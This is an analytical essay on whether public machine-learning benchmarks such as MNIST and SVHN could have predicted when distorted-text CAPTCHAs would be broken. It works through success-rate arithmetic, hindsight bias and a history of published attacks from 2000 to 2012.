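# Whether CAPTCHA breaks could be foreseen from public machine-learning benchmarks

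## What a CAPTCHA assumes about machines, and what would count as a warning

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website sets and marks automatically to tell people from programs. The letters stand for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", and early papers also use the name human interaction proof, or HIP. Typically the visitor types out a distorted word or picks the photographs that show a named thing. Websites use these tests to protect services that a script could abuse by repetition, such as email sign-up forms, ticket searches and online polls. In November 1999, the technology site Slashdot ran a poll asking its readers to name the best graduate school in computer science, and students at Carnegie Mellon University and MIT wrote programs to vote in it. MIT won by 21,156 votes to Carnegie Mellon's 21,032, and no other school reached 1,000, according to *CAPTCHA*,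 the 2003 paper by von Ahn, Blum and colleagues that introduced the theory behind these tests.

The search engine AltaVista ran the first known CAPTCHA in 1997, as Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda (2009) recount in *Remotely Telling Humans and Computers Apart*. In 2000 Yahoo! complained about advertising bots in its chat rooms to researchers at Carnegie Mellon, who designed a distorted-word test that Yahoo! later used.

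A CAPTCHA works only while programs cannot do the task, so the defender is relying on the limits of current AI. Much of what current AI can do is public, because researchers compare their systems on benchmarks, which are open datasets with a fixed scoring rule. This raises the question of whether someone who read the benchmark results could have known in advance when a given kind of CAPTCHA would fail.

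### A security assumption with a date on it

Nobody can prove that programs will never pass a test that people pass because, as von Ahn and colleagues point out, the human brain is a program that passes it, on a mechanistic view. They therefore borrowed a method from cryptography. Cryptographers take a problem that experts cannot solve, such as factoring a 1024-bit number, assume that an attacker can do no better than the experts, and prove that anyone who breaks the system must have solved the problem.

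They define an AI problem as a set of instances, a probability distribution over those instances and a function that gives the right answers, which some fraction of people must be able to supply. A program is a (δ, τ) solution if it answers correctly with probability at least δ and never runs longer than τ. The problem is (δ, τ)-hard if no current program is such a solution and "the AI community agrees it is hard to find such a solution". A CAPTCHA is a test that most people pass and for which any program scoring above a set threshold would yield a solution to a hard AI problem.

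Both parts of that notion of hardness are true only at a given time, because someone can write a program that solves the problem, and the next year's results can change the research community's opinion. The 2003 paper says that hardness here means consensus, and that many AI researchers expected all hard AI problems to be solved eventually. *Can Hard AI Problems Foil Internet Interlopers?*, an article on the same work, set a stricter standard, requiring problems that researchers were confident would stay unsolved for a very long time. Neither gives a figure for how long.

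Von Ahn and colleagues had a reason not to worry much about future breaks. Encrypted files may have to stay secret for years, but a CAPTCHA only has to hold for the short time it takes a visitor to answer it. A program written next year cannot go back and pass this year's tests, so the defender can switch to another problem, but still needs to know when to switch.

They also claimed that a break is good news, because whoever breaks a CAPTCHA has solved a useful AI problem. Until then, websites can use it to tell people from programs. Their example was a program by Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik that could pass Yahoo!'s distorted-word test about 80% of the time. Mori and Malik regarded it as significant progress in text recognition generally. If the claim holds, improving on benchmarks and breaking CAPTCHAs are largely the same activity, so progress in one should be visible in the other.

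Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda surveyed the designs in use by 2009 and concluded that it is difficult to make a CAPTCHA as hard as the AI problem it is based on. Many of the broken designs posed a much narrower problem than the one that inspired them. For example, reading one website's fonts under one website's distortions is far easier than reading text in general. Other designs could often be answered without solving the intended problem. In HumanAuth, visitors separate pictures of nature from pictures of manufactured things. A classifier that used only statistical properties of the image files, with no image recognition, labelled 77.9% of the pictures correctly. Always choosing the more common class would have scored 60.2%. In another test, built on mathematical expressions, so many answers were zero or some other small integer that blind guessing succeeded up to 93% of the time on some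 types of question.

AI researchers learn nothing from a break of that second sort, and nobody could have predicted it from a benchmark. The objection weakens the appeal to consensus but not the 2003 theorems, which concern the exact distribution of instances that a test draws on. Researchers could agree that reading distorted text was an open problem in machine vision, but they had no settled opinion about Yahoo!'s version of it. Von Ahn and colleagues partly conceded this, writing that there was no formal proof that a program able to pass Yahoo!'s test could also read text under other distortions. A benchmark can therefore show at most when programs become able to solve the intended problem, and a design flaw may let them pass the test years earlier.

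### How accurate a program has to be

A problem can count as unsolved because no program gets more than, say, 15% of cases right, but an attacker may need a far lower success rate than that. Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda mention this in passing, but simple arithmetic shows that it matters a great deal.

Most CAPTCHAs repeat a component task, such as naming one character or labelling one photograph. Suppose that a challenge contains n of these judgements, that a program gets each one right with probability a, that its errors are independent, and that it has to get all n right. It survives the first judgement with probability a, the first two with probability a × a, and so on, which gives

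whole-challenge success = a^n

If the defender can tolerate a success rate of t, the test gives way when a^n reaches t. Taking the nth root gives the accuracy at which that happens:

needed accuracy = t^(1/n)

If the tolerance is a 1% pass rate, a program breaks a challenge of twelve judgements, such as the cats-and-dogs test that Microsoft researchers built from twelve photographs, once it is right about 68% of the time on each photograph (0.01^(1/12)). With six judgements the figure is 46%. *Building Segmentation Based Human-Friendly Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) gives a human pass rate of about 90% as the mark of good usability. To reach that rate over twelve judgements, a person has to be right about 99% of the time on each. A program can therefore be about thirty percentage points worse than a person at recognising a photograph and still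 break the test. Modest gains in accuracy also raise the pass rate sharply. Over twelve judgements, 60% accuracy gives a pass rate of 0.2%, 70% gives 1.4%, 80% gives 6.9% and 90% gives 28%.

In *Using Machine Learning to Break Visual Human Interaction Proofs (HIPs)*, Chellapilla and Simard attacked distorted-text tests and used the same product, multiplied by the success rate for segmentation, the step of finding where each character lies. On the test used by Mailblocks, an email service, their program segmented 88.8% of challenges correctly and then recognised 95.9% of the characters. With seven characters per challenge, the overall success rate is 0.888 × 0.959^7, or 66.2%. If a step done once per challenge succeeds with probability s, the per-character accuracy needed for an overall success rate of t on n characters rises to (t/s)^(1/n).

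The choice of t is mostly a matter of money, because a failed automatic attempt costs almost nothing. Chellapilla and Simard set the limit at 1 in 10,000, based on the cost of one automatic trial divided by the cost of having a person carry out the attack. Bursztein, Martin and Mitchell (2011), in *Text-based CAPTCHA Strengths and Weaknesses*, thought this too ambitious, since random guesses can succeed, and called a scheme broken at 1%. They also wanted at least 1,000 unseen challenges in the test set, so that a scheme would be called broken only after ten or more successes. Most published tolerances lie between the two, though Baecher, Fischlin and colleagues, in *CAPTCHAs*, attribute a looser rule of thumb of 5% to the developers of the reCAPTCHA service. They sensibly add that the right tolerance depends on the application, since a spam comment on a blog does less harm than a bot that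 gets into someone's email account. A tolerance of 1% is a reasonable default.

The choice shifts the needed accuracy as follows.

| Tolerance | Six judgements | Eight judgements | Twelve judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 22% | 32% | 46% |
| 1 in 100 | 46% | 56% | 68% |
| 1 in 20 | 61% | 69% | 78% |

In the table, twelve judgements at a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 require only 46% accuracy on each, which is worse than chance when there are two possible answers. Random guessing gets all twelve right once in 4,096 attempts, so a two-way photograph test of that length fails the strict tolerance from the start, even without any progress in AI.

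The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster, because some challenges are badly distorted throughout and others are clean. A program that averages 60% accuracy per judgement, on challenges of twelve judgements each, passes 0.2% of them if its accuracy is the same on every challenge. If its accuracy is 80% on half of the challenges and 40% on the other half, the average is still 60% but it passes 3.4%, nearly all of them from the easier half. Such variation in difficulty always raises the pass rate above a^n for a given average accuracy, so the accuracy needed is lower than the formula gives. At the extreme, where a program gets each challenge either wholly right or wholly wrong, the pass rate is a.

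Retries also help the attacker. A program that passes 1% of the time has an even chance of getting in within 69 attempts. Websites usually respond by limiting attempts from each network address, which gives the program a reason to answer only the challenges it is most likely to get right. Bursztein and colleagues therefore separate coverage, the share of challenges that a program attempts, from precision, the share of its answers that are right, and apply the 1% threshold to precision. If the program in the example above could identify the easy half and skip the rest, its precision would be 6.9%. Baecher and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a site redraws the same challenge on request, so the attacker can read each character in whichever version shows it most clearly.

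Baecher and colleagues suggest accepting an answer with one wrong character, to make the test easier for human visitors. The pass rate then becomes a^n + n × a^(n−1) × (1 − a). At a tolerance of 1%, the accuracy a machine needs on each judgement drops from 68% to 56% for twelve judgements and from 46% to 29% for six.

The defender can respond by increasing n, the number of rounds. Von Ahn and colleagues note that requiring two passes in a row cuts a program's pass rate from 10% to 1%. It also cuts a person's pass rate from 90% to 81%. The defender can fix that by running many rounds and accepting anyone who passes enough of them, but in the general bound the number of rounds grows with the inverse square of the gap between human and machine success rates. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the bound, and visitors will not tolerate many such increases.

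### What foreseeing a break would take

Once we know the accuracy needed to break a CAPTCHA, we can define a warning fairly precisely. It is a result on a public benchmark that tests the component task in a form close enough to the CAPTCHA's for the score to carry over. A score on cleanly separated characters is poor evidence of how well a machine reads overlapping ones. A benchmark with a thousand categories is harder than telling cats from dogs, so even a mediocre score on it may be a sufficient warning.

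A result on that benchmark must also have passed the needed accuracy before the break caused harm. The interval between the two is the lead time, which is negative if the break came first. Hernandez-Castro and Ribagorda observe that some websites changed their tests without telling anyone that they had been beaten, so some attacks have probably never appeared in print. Any delay in announcing a break makes its published date later than the real one, which makes the measured lead time too long and the benchmark seem more predictive than it was.

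A benchmark result becomes a warning only when someone connects it with a CAPTCHA. That person had to know how many judgements (n) a challenge contained and what machine pass rate the defender could tolerate, and had to see that the accuracy needed on each judgement was the nth root of that rate. Chellapilla and colleagues had published both the product formula and a tolerance by 2005, so from that year at the latest, someone who read both the security papers and the benchmark results could have made the connection without new theory.

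The most easily forgotten requirement is that a warning should raise few false alarms. The belief that all hard AI problems will be solved eventually is consistent with every CAPTCHA break so far, but it was useless to a defender because it applied equally to all tests and gave no date. The forecast by Chellapilla and colleagues that advances in computer vision and faster computers would make existing tests ineffective was sound, but nobody could have used it to schedule a replacement either. A benchmark threshold is an improvement because it gives a date, but one must also count how often that date is wrong. If benchmark scores pass the needed accuracy for ten kinds of CAPTCHA and only three of them are broken in the following few years, a defender who acted on every signal would have redesigned seven too early.

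Even that count could be misleading, because a test that survives after the signal may have been breakable all along without anyone publishing a break. Attackers could already buy answers from services that employ people to solve CAPTCHAs, and where labour is cheap enough, they have little reason to write a program.

### The trouble with looking back

Anyone who searches old benchmark tables today already knows which CAPTCHAs were broken. People who know an outcome tend to overrate how likely it looked beforehand, which psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of the original paper, describes the classic 1975 experiments in full. Students in Israel read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes. One group estimated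 the probability of each outcome. Four other groups read the same text with an added sentence saying which outcome had really happened, but for three of these groups the sentence was false.

Readers who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, readers gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts readers considered important. They thought it important that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" if they believed the British had won, but much less important if they believed the Gurkas had.

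Asking people to ignore the outcome made little difference. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told participants to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the gap was still 9.2 points. It was 8.7 points when other participants guessed how students who didn't know the outcome had answered. People also misremembered their own forecasts. After estimating the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, they later remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

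The review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) reports more than 800 scholarly papers on the effect. Replications of the 1975 design have had mixed results. *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (Chen and colleagues, 2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and again found the bias, with a mean standardised effect of 0.60. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, also lists two failed replications, from 2024 and 2025. The size of the bias in any particular setting is therefore uncertain, but it would make every CAPTCHA break look more foreseeable than it was.

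The shift in relevance is probably the greater danger for this subject. A reader who knows that programs learned to tell cats from dogs will look first at the image-classification results and overlook the other benchmarks that were improving at the same time and led to nothing. Fischhoff quotes the historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who wrote of the attack on Pearl Harbor that a signal is always clear after the event but is obscure and full of conflicting meanings beforehand.

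The best evidence is a dated forecast that someone wrote down before the break. Its wording doesn't change, as memories do, and it shows that someone drew the inference from the information available at the time. The next best evidence is what designers wrote about how hard their own tests were, which the consensus definition of 2003 at least encouraged them to record. Where neither survives, one can still apply t^(1/n) to the old benchmark results, provided that the tolerance and the choice of benchmark stay the same for every kind of test, including those that were not broken. People keep quoting the forecasts that came true, so a fair count has to include those that named a year and missed it.

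## Digit recognition and the first distorted-text CAPTCHAs, 1998 to 2008

Distorted text was the first CAPTCHA family in wide use. Its component task is naming a single character, and from 1998 researchers had a public benchmark for a similar task in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 for training a program and 10,000 for testing it. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, recommend it to people who want to try a learning method on real data without much preparation. Every digit is the same size and centred in its picture, so a program tested on MNIST has to identify each digit but never has to find it.

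*Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) compared the methods of the day on handwritten digits, including convolutional neural networks, which learn small visual features and detect them anywhere in an image. *Shape Context* (Belongie, Malik and Puzicha, 2000) reported an error rate of 0.63% without neural networks, lower than any other published technique. Microsoft researchers Simard, Steinkraus and Platt reduced the rate to 0.4% with a convolutional network in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003). Their main advice was to make the training set as large as possible, and they enlarged theirs with copies of the digits that they bent and stretched much as CAPTCHA designers were distorting letters.

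That progress cut the number of mistakes on the 10,000 test digits from 63 to 40. By 2012 the record was 27 (Deng, 2012, *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digit Images for Machine Learning Research*).

These gains made almost no difference to an attacker. Yahoo!'s distorted words averaged 4.8 letters, so a program that could find the letters had to identify each one correctly only 38% of the time to pass 1% of challenges (0.01^(1/4.8)). For eight characters, about the most that websites used, the figure is 56%. MNIST scores were above 99% by the end of 2000. Letters in a CAPTCHA are harder to recognize than MNIST digits, because there are 26 of them and they appear against clutter, but accuracy could fall far below 99% and still be enough. The doubtful assumption is that the program can find the letters, which MNIST scores do not measure.

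### From digits to Gimpy

Yahoo! used EZ-Gimpy, which shows one warped English word on a textured background. A harder test, Gimpy, shows ten words overlaid in pairs, and the visitor has to name three of them. Both came from the Carnegie Mellon group, which Yahoo! had approached in September 2000, according to Robinson (2002), in *Up to the Challenge*. The shape-context paper, whose technique later defeated EZ-Gimpy, appeared that November, at about the time the test was being designed.

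A shape context describes a point on an object's outline by the approximate distance and direction of the outline's other points. Two shapes match if their points have similar surroundings. The program then bends one shape onto the other and measures how much bending that takes, which suits both handwriting and deliberately warped letters.

Mori and Malik, in *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (2003), cite the MNIST result and build on the same method. They wrote two programs. One looked for likely letters, strung them together and kept only strings that formed one of the 561 words in EZ-Gimpy's dictionary. It read 158 of 191 challenges, or 83%. The other compared whole words and read 176, or 92%. Gimpy's overlapping words hid individual letters too well for the first approach, but the whole-word program named three correct words in 33% of challenges. With only 24 challenges tested,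 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 55%, but even 16% is far above any tolerance in use for automated solving.

Robinson dates the break to September 2002, before the paper appeared, when the success rates were a little lower, at over 80% for EZ-Gimpy and about 20% for Gimpy. She also describes an earlier attack by Henry Baird and Monica Chew, who modified a program for reading printed text until it passed about 20% of the time. Their program always solved the same challenges, so Yahoo! could in principle have stopped using those. Under a 1% tolerance the attack was still a break, and it came from commercial-style text recognition rather than from work on handwritten digits.

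Malik told Robinson that it would be hard to create a character-recognition CAPTCHA that held up for long. He reasoned that the designers had tested Gimpy against ordinary text-recognition software, which has to work far faster than a person reads, and that software without that speed requirement could be much more powerful. The date of this forecast is known, and Malik had worked on both the benchmark and the break, but he did not say when such CAPTCHAs would fail. Manuel Blum and Luis von Ahn, who had posed the challenge, were confident that they could design something better.

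Even Malik did not expect every good digit recogniser to work on CAPTCHAs. He and Mori named LeCun's convolutional networks as one of the most plausible alternatives to their own method, but wrote that it was "not obvious" the networks could handle deliberately misleading clutter. A reader of MNIST scores in 2003 had no better grounds for confidence than Mori and Malik did.

### Six schemes and one network

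Patrice Simard worked on both digit recognition and CAPTCHAs. He co-wrote two papers presented at a conference in August 2003. One reported his team's MNIST record, and the other was about using character recognition and segmentation to tell computers from people. Microsoft had been running such a test on its Hotmail sign-up page since 2002. In 2004, Simard and Kumar Chellapilla used the network design from the MNIST paper to attack other companies' CAPTCHAs.

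Chellapilla and Simard labelled 2,500 challenges from each scheme by hand. For each scheme, they wrote a custom program to clean up the images and cut them into characters, then trained the network on those characters. They used the same network design for every scheme and did not use a dictionary.

| Scheme | Average length | Segmentation | Recognition per character | Whole-challenge success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
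| Mailblocks | 7 | 88.8% | 95.9% | 66.2% |
| Register.com | 5 | 95.4% | 87.1% | 47.8% |
| Yahoo!, from August 2004 | 5 | 58.4% | 95.2% | 45.7% |
| Yahoo!, EZ-Gimpy | 4.8 | 56.2% | 90.3% | 34.4% |
| Ticketmaster | 6.23 | 16.6% | 82.3% | 4.9% |
| Google | 6.5 | 10.2% | 89.3% | 4.9% |

All six CAPTCHAs fail if programs may pass no more than 1% of the time, and they miss Chellapilla and Simard's limit of 1 in 10,000 by a wide margin. Yahoo!'s replacement for EZ-Gimpy used random letters and digits crossed by lines and arcs, yet this method passed it more often than it passed the original. However, the method did not use EZ-Gimpy's dictionary, so the result makes EZ-Gimpy look stronger than it was. Mori and Malik's 92% success rate depended on knowing its 561 words, and guessing one of those words at random passes about 18 times in 10,000.

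Recognition rates in the table vary only from 82% to 96%, while segmentation rates vary from 10% to 95% and account for most of the difference between strong and weak schemes. On Google's test, whose letters often touched, perfect recognition would have raised the pass rate from 4.9% to 10.2%, and perfect segmentation would have raised it to 48%. Yet segmentation had already taken most of the development time, while the recognition network had needed only training examples.

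Chellapilla and Simard describe seven schemes but give results for six. The one they left out was the test on Microsoft's own MSN service.

### People against the network

*Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition in Reading based Human Interaction* (Chellapilla, Larson and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people could still read some distorted characters better than machines could. The researchers recruited 44 employees of a large software company and showed them single characters in boxes, ten to a screen, so participants did not have to segment them. The characters came from a set of 31 letters and digits in one typeface, which left out five that are easily confused, such as O and 0. The network came from the same MNIST work. For each condition, the researchers generated 110,000 characters, trained the network on 90,000 and tested it on 10,000 others.

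Each of the seven experiments increased one kind of distortion beyond what a real website would use. "Global warp" bends the whole character, and "local warp" ripples its strokes. Arcs in the text colour add false strokes, while arcs in the background colour cut through real ones. The table combines the human results described in the study with the network's error rates for closely matching settings, which Chellapilla and colleagues reported in their design paper of the same year.

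| Distortion | Network accuracy, mildest to most severe | People |
|---|---|---|
| Local warp | 99.99% to 96.5% | As good at the mildest level, poor at the two most severe |
| Global warp | 99.96% to 95.2% | Slightly worse, but above 85% |
| Thin arcs across the character | 99.96% to 96.9% | High at first, then falling quickly |
| Thick arcs across the character | 99.7% to 66.0% | Falling faster than the network |
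| Thick arcs beside the character | At least 99.6% | Near 100% |
| Thin background arcs | At least 99.9% | Near 100% |
| Thick background arcs | 99.99% to 98.8% | Near 100%, then a mild drop |

The network did as well as people or better in all seven experiments. The comparison favoured the network, which had been trained on 90,000 examples of the same distortion and typeface, while the employees had had no practice. The 2004 attacks, with only 1,600 labelled challenges for training, were less accurate. But a CAPTCHA needs a setting at which people succeed and programs fail, and the researchers found none. Wherever the network did badly, people did worse, because thick arcs had destroyed too much of the character for anyone to read it.

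Chellapilla and colleagues concluded that designers could no longer rely on recognition to add much strength and would have to rely on segmentation, the task of locating and separating the characters. They expected this to stay difficult for longer because a program that doesn't know where the characters are has to try many positions, most of which contain only fragments or accidental shapes. It must learn to reject these, and there are far more kinds of non-character than any training set can cover. It then has to choose the right combination of candidates, and picking the correct 8 out of 20 at random succeeds once in 125,970 attempts. MNIST tests none of these abilities because each of its images contains a single centered digit.

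### Lines that pass for letters

They advised filling the picture with false characters. They drew arcs in the same colour as the text and about as thick as its strokes, so that a program would keep mistaking pieces of arc for letters. Microsoft put a similar design on its Hotmail sign-up page. When they ran a trained network across such a picture, it found between one and four false characters for every real one.

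The argument for the design was stronger than the evidence. Chellapilla and colleagues described how one might build an automatic segmenter, by running the recogniser everywhere in the image and choosing the most probable combination of candidates, but they had no results from one. They gave the odds of guessing the combination at random as between 1 in 12,870 and 1 in 10.5 million. An attacker doesn't guess at random, so those odds don't limit an attack's success rate.

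The scheme was also harder for people than it seemed. In a test, 38 employees correctly identified just over 91% of individual characters in one version and 89% in a more crowded one. If errors were independent, 91% accuracy per character would mean that a person passed an eight-character challenge only 47% of the time. Errors usually cluster, so the real pass rate would be higher, but the target for a usable test was for people to pass around 90% of whole challenges.

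Jeff Yan and Ahmad Salah El Ahmad, of Newcastle University, attacked the scheme in the summer of 2007. *A Low-cost Attack on a Microsoft CAPTCHA* (Yan and Salah El Ahmad, 2008) reports that they studied 100 challenges, wrote a segmentation program and ran it on 500 new ones. It separated the characters correctly in 92% of the new challenges, taking about 80 milliseconds for each on a desktop computer. The program relied on regularities that the two researchers had noticed by eye, such as the usual size and position of the arcs and the fixed length of eight characters, and had no learning component.

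They estimated their overall success rate of 61% without running a recogniser, by combining their segmentation rate with the 95% accuracy per character that Microsoft's researchers had reported (0.92 × 0.95^8). The estimate is probably low, because the characters on the live site were less distorted than those in Microsoft's experiments. The arcs had been in use since about May 2004, so the design had gone about three years without being broken by a published attack.

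Microsoft's CAPTCHA may have fallen to unpublished attacks sooner than to published ones. Yan and Salah El Ahmad told Microsoft about their attack in September 2007 and, at its request, did not announce it until 10 April 2008, more than six months later. In January 2008 PWNtcha, a website that rated CAPTCHAs, still called the scheme "very good". In February a security firm analysed a bot that was opening Microsoft mail accounts and passing the test 30 to 35% of the time. The bot sent each picture to a remote server, and it was unclear whether a program or cheap human labour solved it there.

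### Design errors or machine learning

Yan and Salah El Ahmad believed the big companies' schemes failed because nobody who helped design them had a security engineer's habit of asking what can go wrong. In earlier work they had beaten several simpler CAPTCHAs almost every time by counting the pixels in each character, since the warping changed a letter's shape but not its number of pixels. The best commercial text-recognition software had failed on those same schemes. If this explanation is right in general, better machine learning had little to do with the breaks, and nobody could have foreseen them from benchmark error rates.

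The Microsoft results allow a rough estimate of how much the attacks depended on machine learning. If an attacker in 2004 had the same segmentation programs as Chellapilla and Simard but a poor recogniser, right on only half of the characters, Register.com and both Yahoo! schemes would still have failed at the 1% tolerance, with pass rates between 1.8% and 3%. Mailblocks (0.7%), Ticketmaster (0.2%), Google (0.1%) and the Microsoft scheme that Yan and Salah El Ahmad attacked (about 0.4%) would have stayed below that threshold. Machine learning therefore made the difference for only some schemes at 1%, and for none at 1 in 10,000, where all of them would have failed even with the poor recogniser.

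The simple-means explanation therefore fits the segmentation half of these attacks very well in both 2004 and 2007, but it fits the recognition half only where a shortcut like pixel counting existed. The 61% estimate itself relies on a neural network's accuracy per character. If that accuracy had been below 57%, the attack's success rate would have been under 1%.

The two explanations also overlap. Leaving the letters easy to separate was a design error only because programs could read separated letters, warped or not. Gimpy's designers had checked their test against the text-recognition software on the market. That check was sensible if the software represented the limit of what machines could do, but public MNIST results were evidence that machines could do more.

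Microsoft's team had set the record on the digit-recognition benchmark, so it moved the difficulty of its own test from recognition to segmentation. That was the right response to the benchmark, but the new design still failed because its arcs had regularities that anyone could see after collecting 100 challenges. No public dataset contained similar regularities.

### Crowded letters

Google pushed the letters together to make them touch. Yan and Salah El Ahmad's method segmented 12 of 100 Google challenges, for an estimated pass rate of 8.7%. Chellapilla and Simard had segmented 10.2% four years earlier. These results show no sign of much progress, though Google may have changed its test in between and a sample of 100 is small. Both results count as breaks under a 1% tolerance, but both relied on challenges that still had gaps between the letters. Yan and Salah El Ahmad wrote that closing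 those gaps would defeat their attack entirely, and Google seemed to have fixed the weakness by the time their paper went to press.

Crowding characters together had to be done carefully. Yahoo! adopted it in March 2008, and Yan and Salah El Ahmad soon estimated that an automated attack could pass 25.9% of the challenges, partly because the width of the text revealed the number of characters. Crowding also confused people, because "cl" can look like "d" and "rn" like "m". Such pairs made about 6% of Google's challenges and 10% of Yahoo!'s ambiguous or unreadable. Yan and Salah El Ahmad still thought crowding was the most promising defence available, and they doubted that any single segmentation attack would ever work on all text CAPTCHAs.

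MNIST gave a good warning for schemes whose characters a simple program could separate. By November 2000, accuracy on isolated digits was far above the level needed to break them. The first published report of the EZ-Gimpy break followed two years later, and the 2004 attack added breaks of other schemes. EZ-Gimpy was in effect obsolete when Yahoo! installed it. Predicting from the same scores that programs would soon read crowded text would have been a false alarm, because generic solvers for such text arrived only in the following decade. The MNIST record kept improving in the meantime, but it didn't measure whether a program could tell where one letter stopped and the next began.

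Cursive handwriting was a closer guide, because its letters also run into one another. Chellapilla and Simard wrote at the start of their 2004 paper that reading high-resolution print had been virtually solved for ten years, while recognition of cursive handwriting was still too poor for most people to rely on.

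## House-number reading and the end of distorted text, 2011 to 2017

In 2011, crowding letters together was still the best defence available to designers of distorted text. That October, Bursztein and colleagues tested crowding and other defences on fifteen schemes then in use on popular websites. They collected 11,000 challenges from each scheme and paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, to label them. They attacked all fifteen schemes with one program, which was trained on 500 challenges and tested on 1,000 new ones.

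| Main defence | Share of the program's answers that were right |
|---|---|
| Confusing background | Captcha.net 73%, NIH 72%, Blizzard 70%, Authorize 66%, Reddit 42%, Skyrock 2% |
| Lines through the text | Slashdot 35%, Digg 20%, CNN 16% |
| Crowded letters | Megaupload 93%, eBay 43%, Baidu 5%, Google 0%, reCAPTCHA 0% |
| Not stated | Wikipedia 25% |

Thirteen of the fifteen schemes failed at the 1% tolerance. Crowding did little to protect eBay's scheme because its challenges always contained six digits of nearly equal width, so the program could guess the boundaries even where digits touched. Google varied both the number of characters and their size, which prevented such guesses. Bursztein and colleagues wrote that Google's scheme remained unbroken after more than four years, although Yan and Salah El Ahmad had beaten it in 2008, when some of its letters still had gaps between them.

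The survey is also a rare case of security researchers using a machine-learning benchmark to plan an attack. Many methods score between 97% and 99.5% on MNIST, which is far more accurate than breaking a CAPTCHA requires. Bursztein and colleagues therefore chose their recogniser for speed and ease of use, and reported that recognition "was never the bottleneck". They spent at least a year writing the program, but then broke the last three schemes in under three hours.

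Bursztein and colleagues also suggested a possible attack on Google's scheme using a neural network that recognises characters without first cutting the text into pieces. Researchers had published that idea by 1993. Bursztein and colleagues gave no results for it and still recommended crowding as the main defence. From then on, the benchmark result to watch for was a program reading a whole string of characters without a separate segmentation step.

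### Digits photographed in the street

*Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues, 2011) introduced Street View House Numbers (SVHN), a dataset of more than 600,000 digits from the street-level photographs in Google's maps. The researchers intended it as a harder successor to MNIST. The best program in their first tests identified 90.6% of the digits, and they estimated that people could identify 98.0%.

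In two ways, SVHN was closer to crowded CAPTCHA text than MNIST was. Its digits came in many fonts and colours, on varied backgrounds, and were often blurred or in shadow. Many of the pictures also showed parts of neighbouring digits, so a program had to name the digit in the middle and ignore the others. Attackers face a similar difficulty with crowded text, because a window that includes one whole letter usually includes parts of the next.

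Although house numbers resembled CAPTCHA text, people put them up to be read, and the digits usually have gaps between them. To read complete numbers, Netzer and colleagues built a system that looked for places to cut between the digits, tried the recogniser on the resulting pieces and kept the most plausible combination. They assumed that the digits stood side by side without overlapping, whereas Google deliberately ran the characters in its CAPTCHA together.

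Researchers could download SVHN either as complete house numbers or as single digits that people had already located and cropped, and nearly all of them chose the single digits. Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that they knew of no earlier published work that used the complete numbers. They overlooked a test by Netzer and colleagues, who had found their own system still far from human performance on complete numbers. But nobody was regularly publishing scores on complete numbers, the version of the task that mattered most for CAPTCHAs.

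Progress on single digits was fast. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to House Numbers Digit Classification*, Sermanet, Chintala and LeCun (2012) cut the error rate by 45% with the type of network that LeCun had earlier used on MNIST. The conference version, which Google lists under Chintala and LeCun (2012), gives a slightly better result. In 2013 a network design called maxout, in which each unit passes on the largest of several values, roughly halved the error again. *Improving Deep Neural Networks with Probabilistic Maxout Units* (2013) reports an error of 2.47% for maxout and 2.39% for a variant.

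| Date | Best error rate on single digits | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 9.4% | Netzer and colleagues |
| April 2012 | 5.15% | Sermanet and colleagues |
| 2012, conference version | 4.90% | Chintala and LeCun |
| 2013 | 2.47% | *Improving Deep Neural Networks with Probabilistic Maxout Units* |
| December 2013 | 2.16% | Goodfellow and colleagues |

The table leaves out results that averaged several networks. None of the listed error rates is below the 2.0% estimated for people, though *Inception Recurrent Convolutional Neural Network for Object Recognition* (2017) later reported 1.74%.

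Every method that Netzer and colleagues tried on SVHN in 2011 exceeded the 56% per-character accuracy needed to break an eight-character CAPTCHA, with scores from 63.3% to 90.6%. The best method would have passed about 45% of eight-character challenges (0.906^8) if recognition had been the only obstacle. SVHN scores, like MNIST scores, were therefore above the threshold from the start, while Google's crowded text remained unbroken.

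### Another ten years

In June 2012 Luis von Ahn, who co-invented the CAPTCHA and had worked on reCAPTCHA, told the *Philadelphia Inquirer* that people could probably beat computers for another ten years. The ten-year figure is the reporter's paraphrase, but the newspaper quotes him directly as being certain that computers would match people "at some point". He also said that 92% of people solved reCAPTCHA correctly. According to the article, reCAPTCHA's letters became more distorted whenever too many spammers got through.

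Sermanet and colleagues had published their SVHN result two months earlier. Whether it contradicted him depends on what he meant by beating the machines.

Suppose he meant that people would remain more accurate than programs until 2022. On single house-number digits, the programs' error rate had already dropped from 9.4% to 5.15% in one step, and two more drops of the same proportion would have taken it to about 1.5%, below the human rate. Two results don't make a reliable trend, and nobody knew how long the next drops would take, but ten years would have been a cautious guess for how long programs would need to match people on digits.

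Distorted words were harder for programs. To match a human pass rate of 92% on eight characters, a program has to locate each character and then read it correctly about 99% of the time. At 94.85% per character, it would pass about 66% of challenges even if someone had already marked each character's position. The SVHN results of June 2012 were therefore consistent with people continuing to outperform programs on whole words for several more years.

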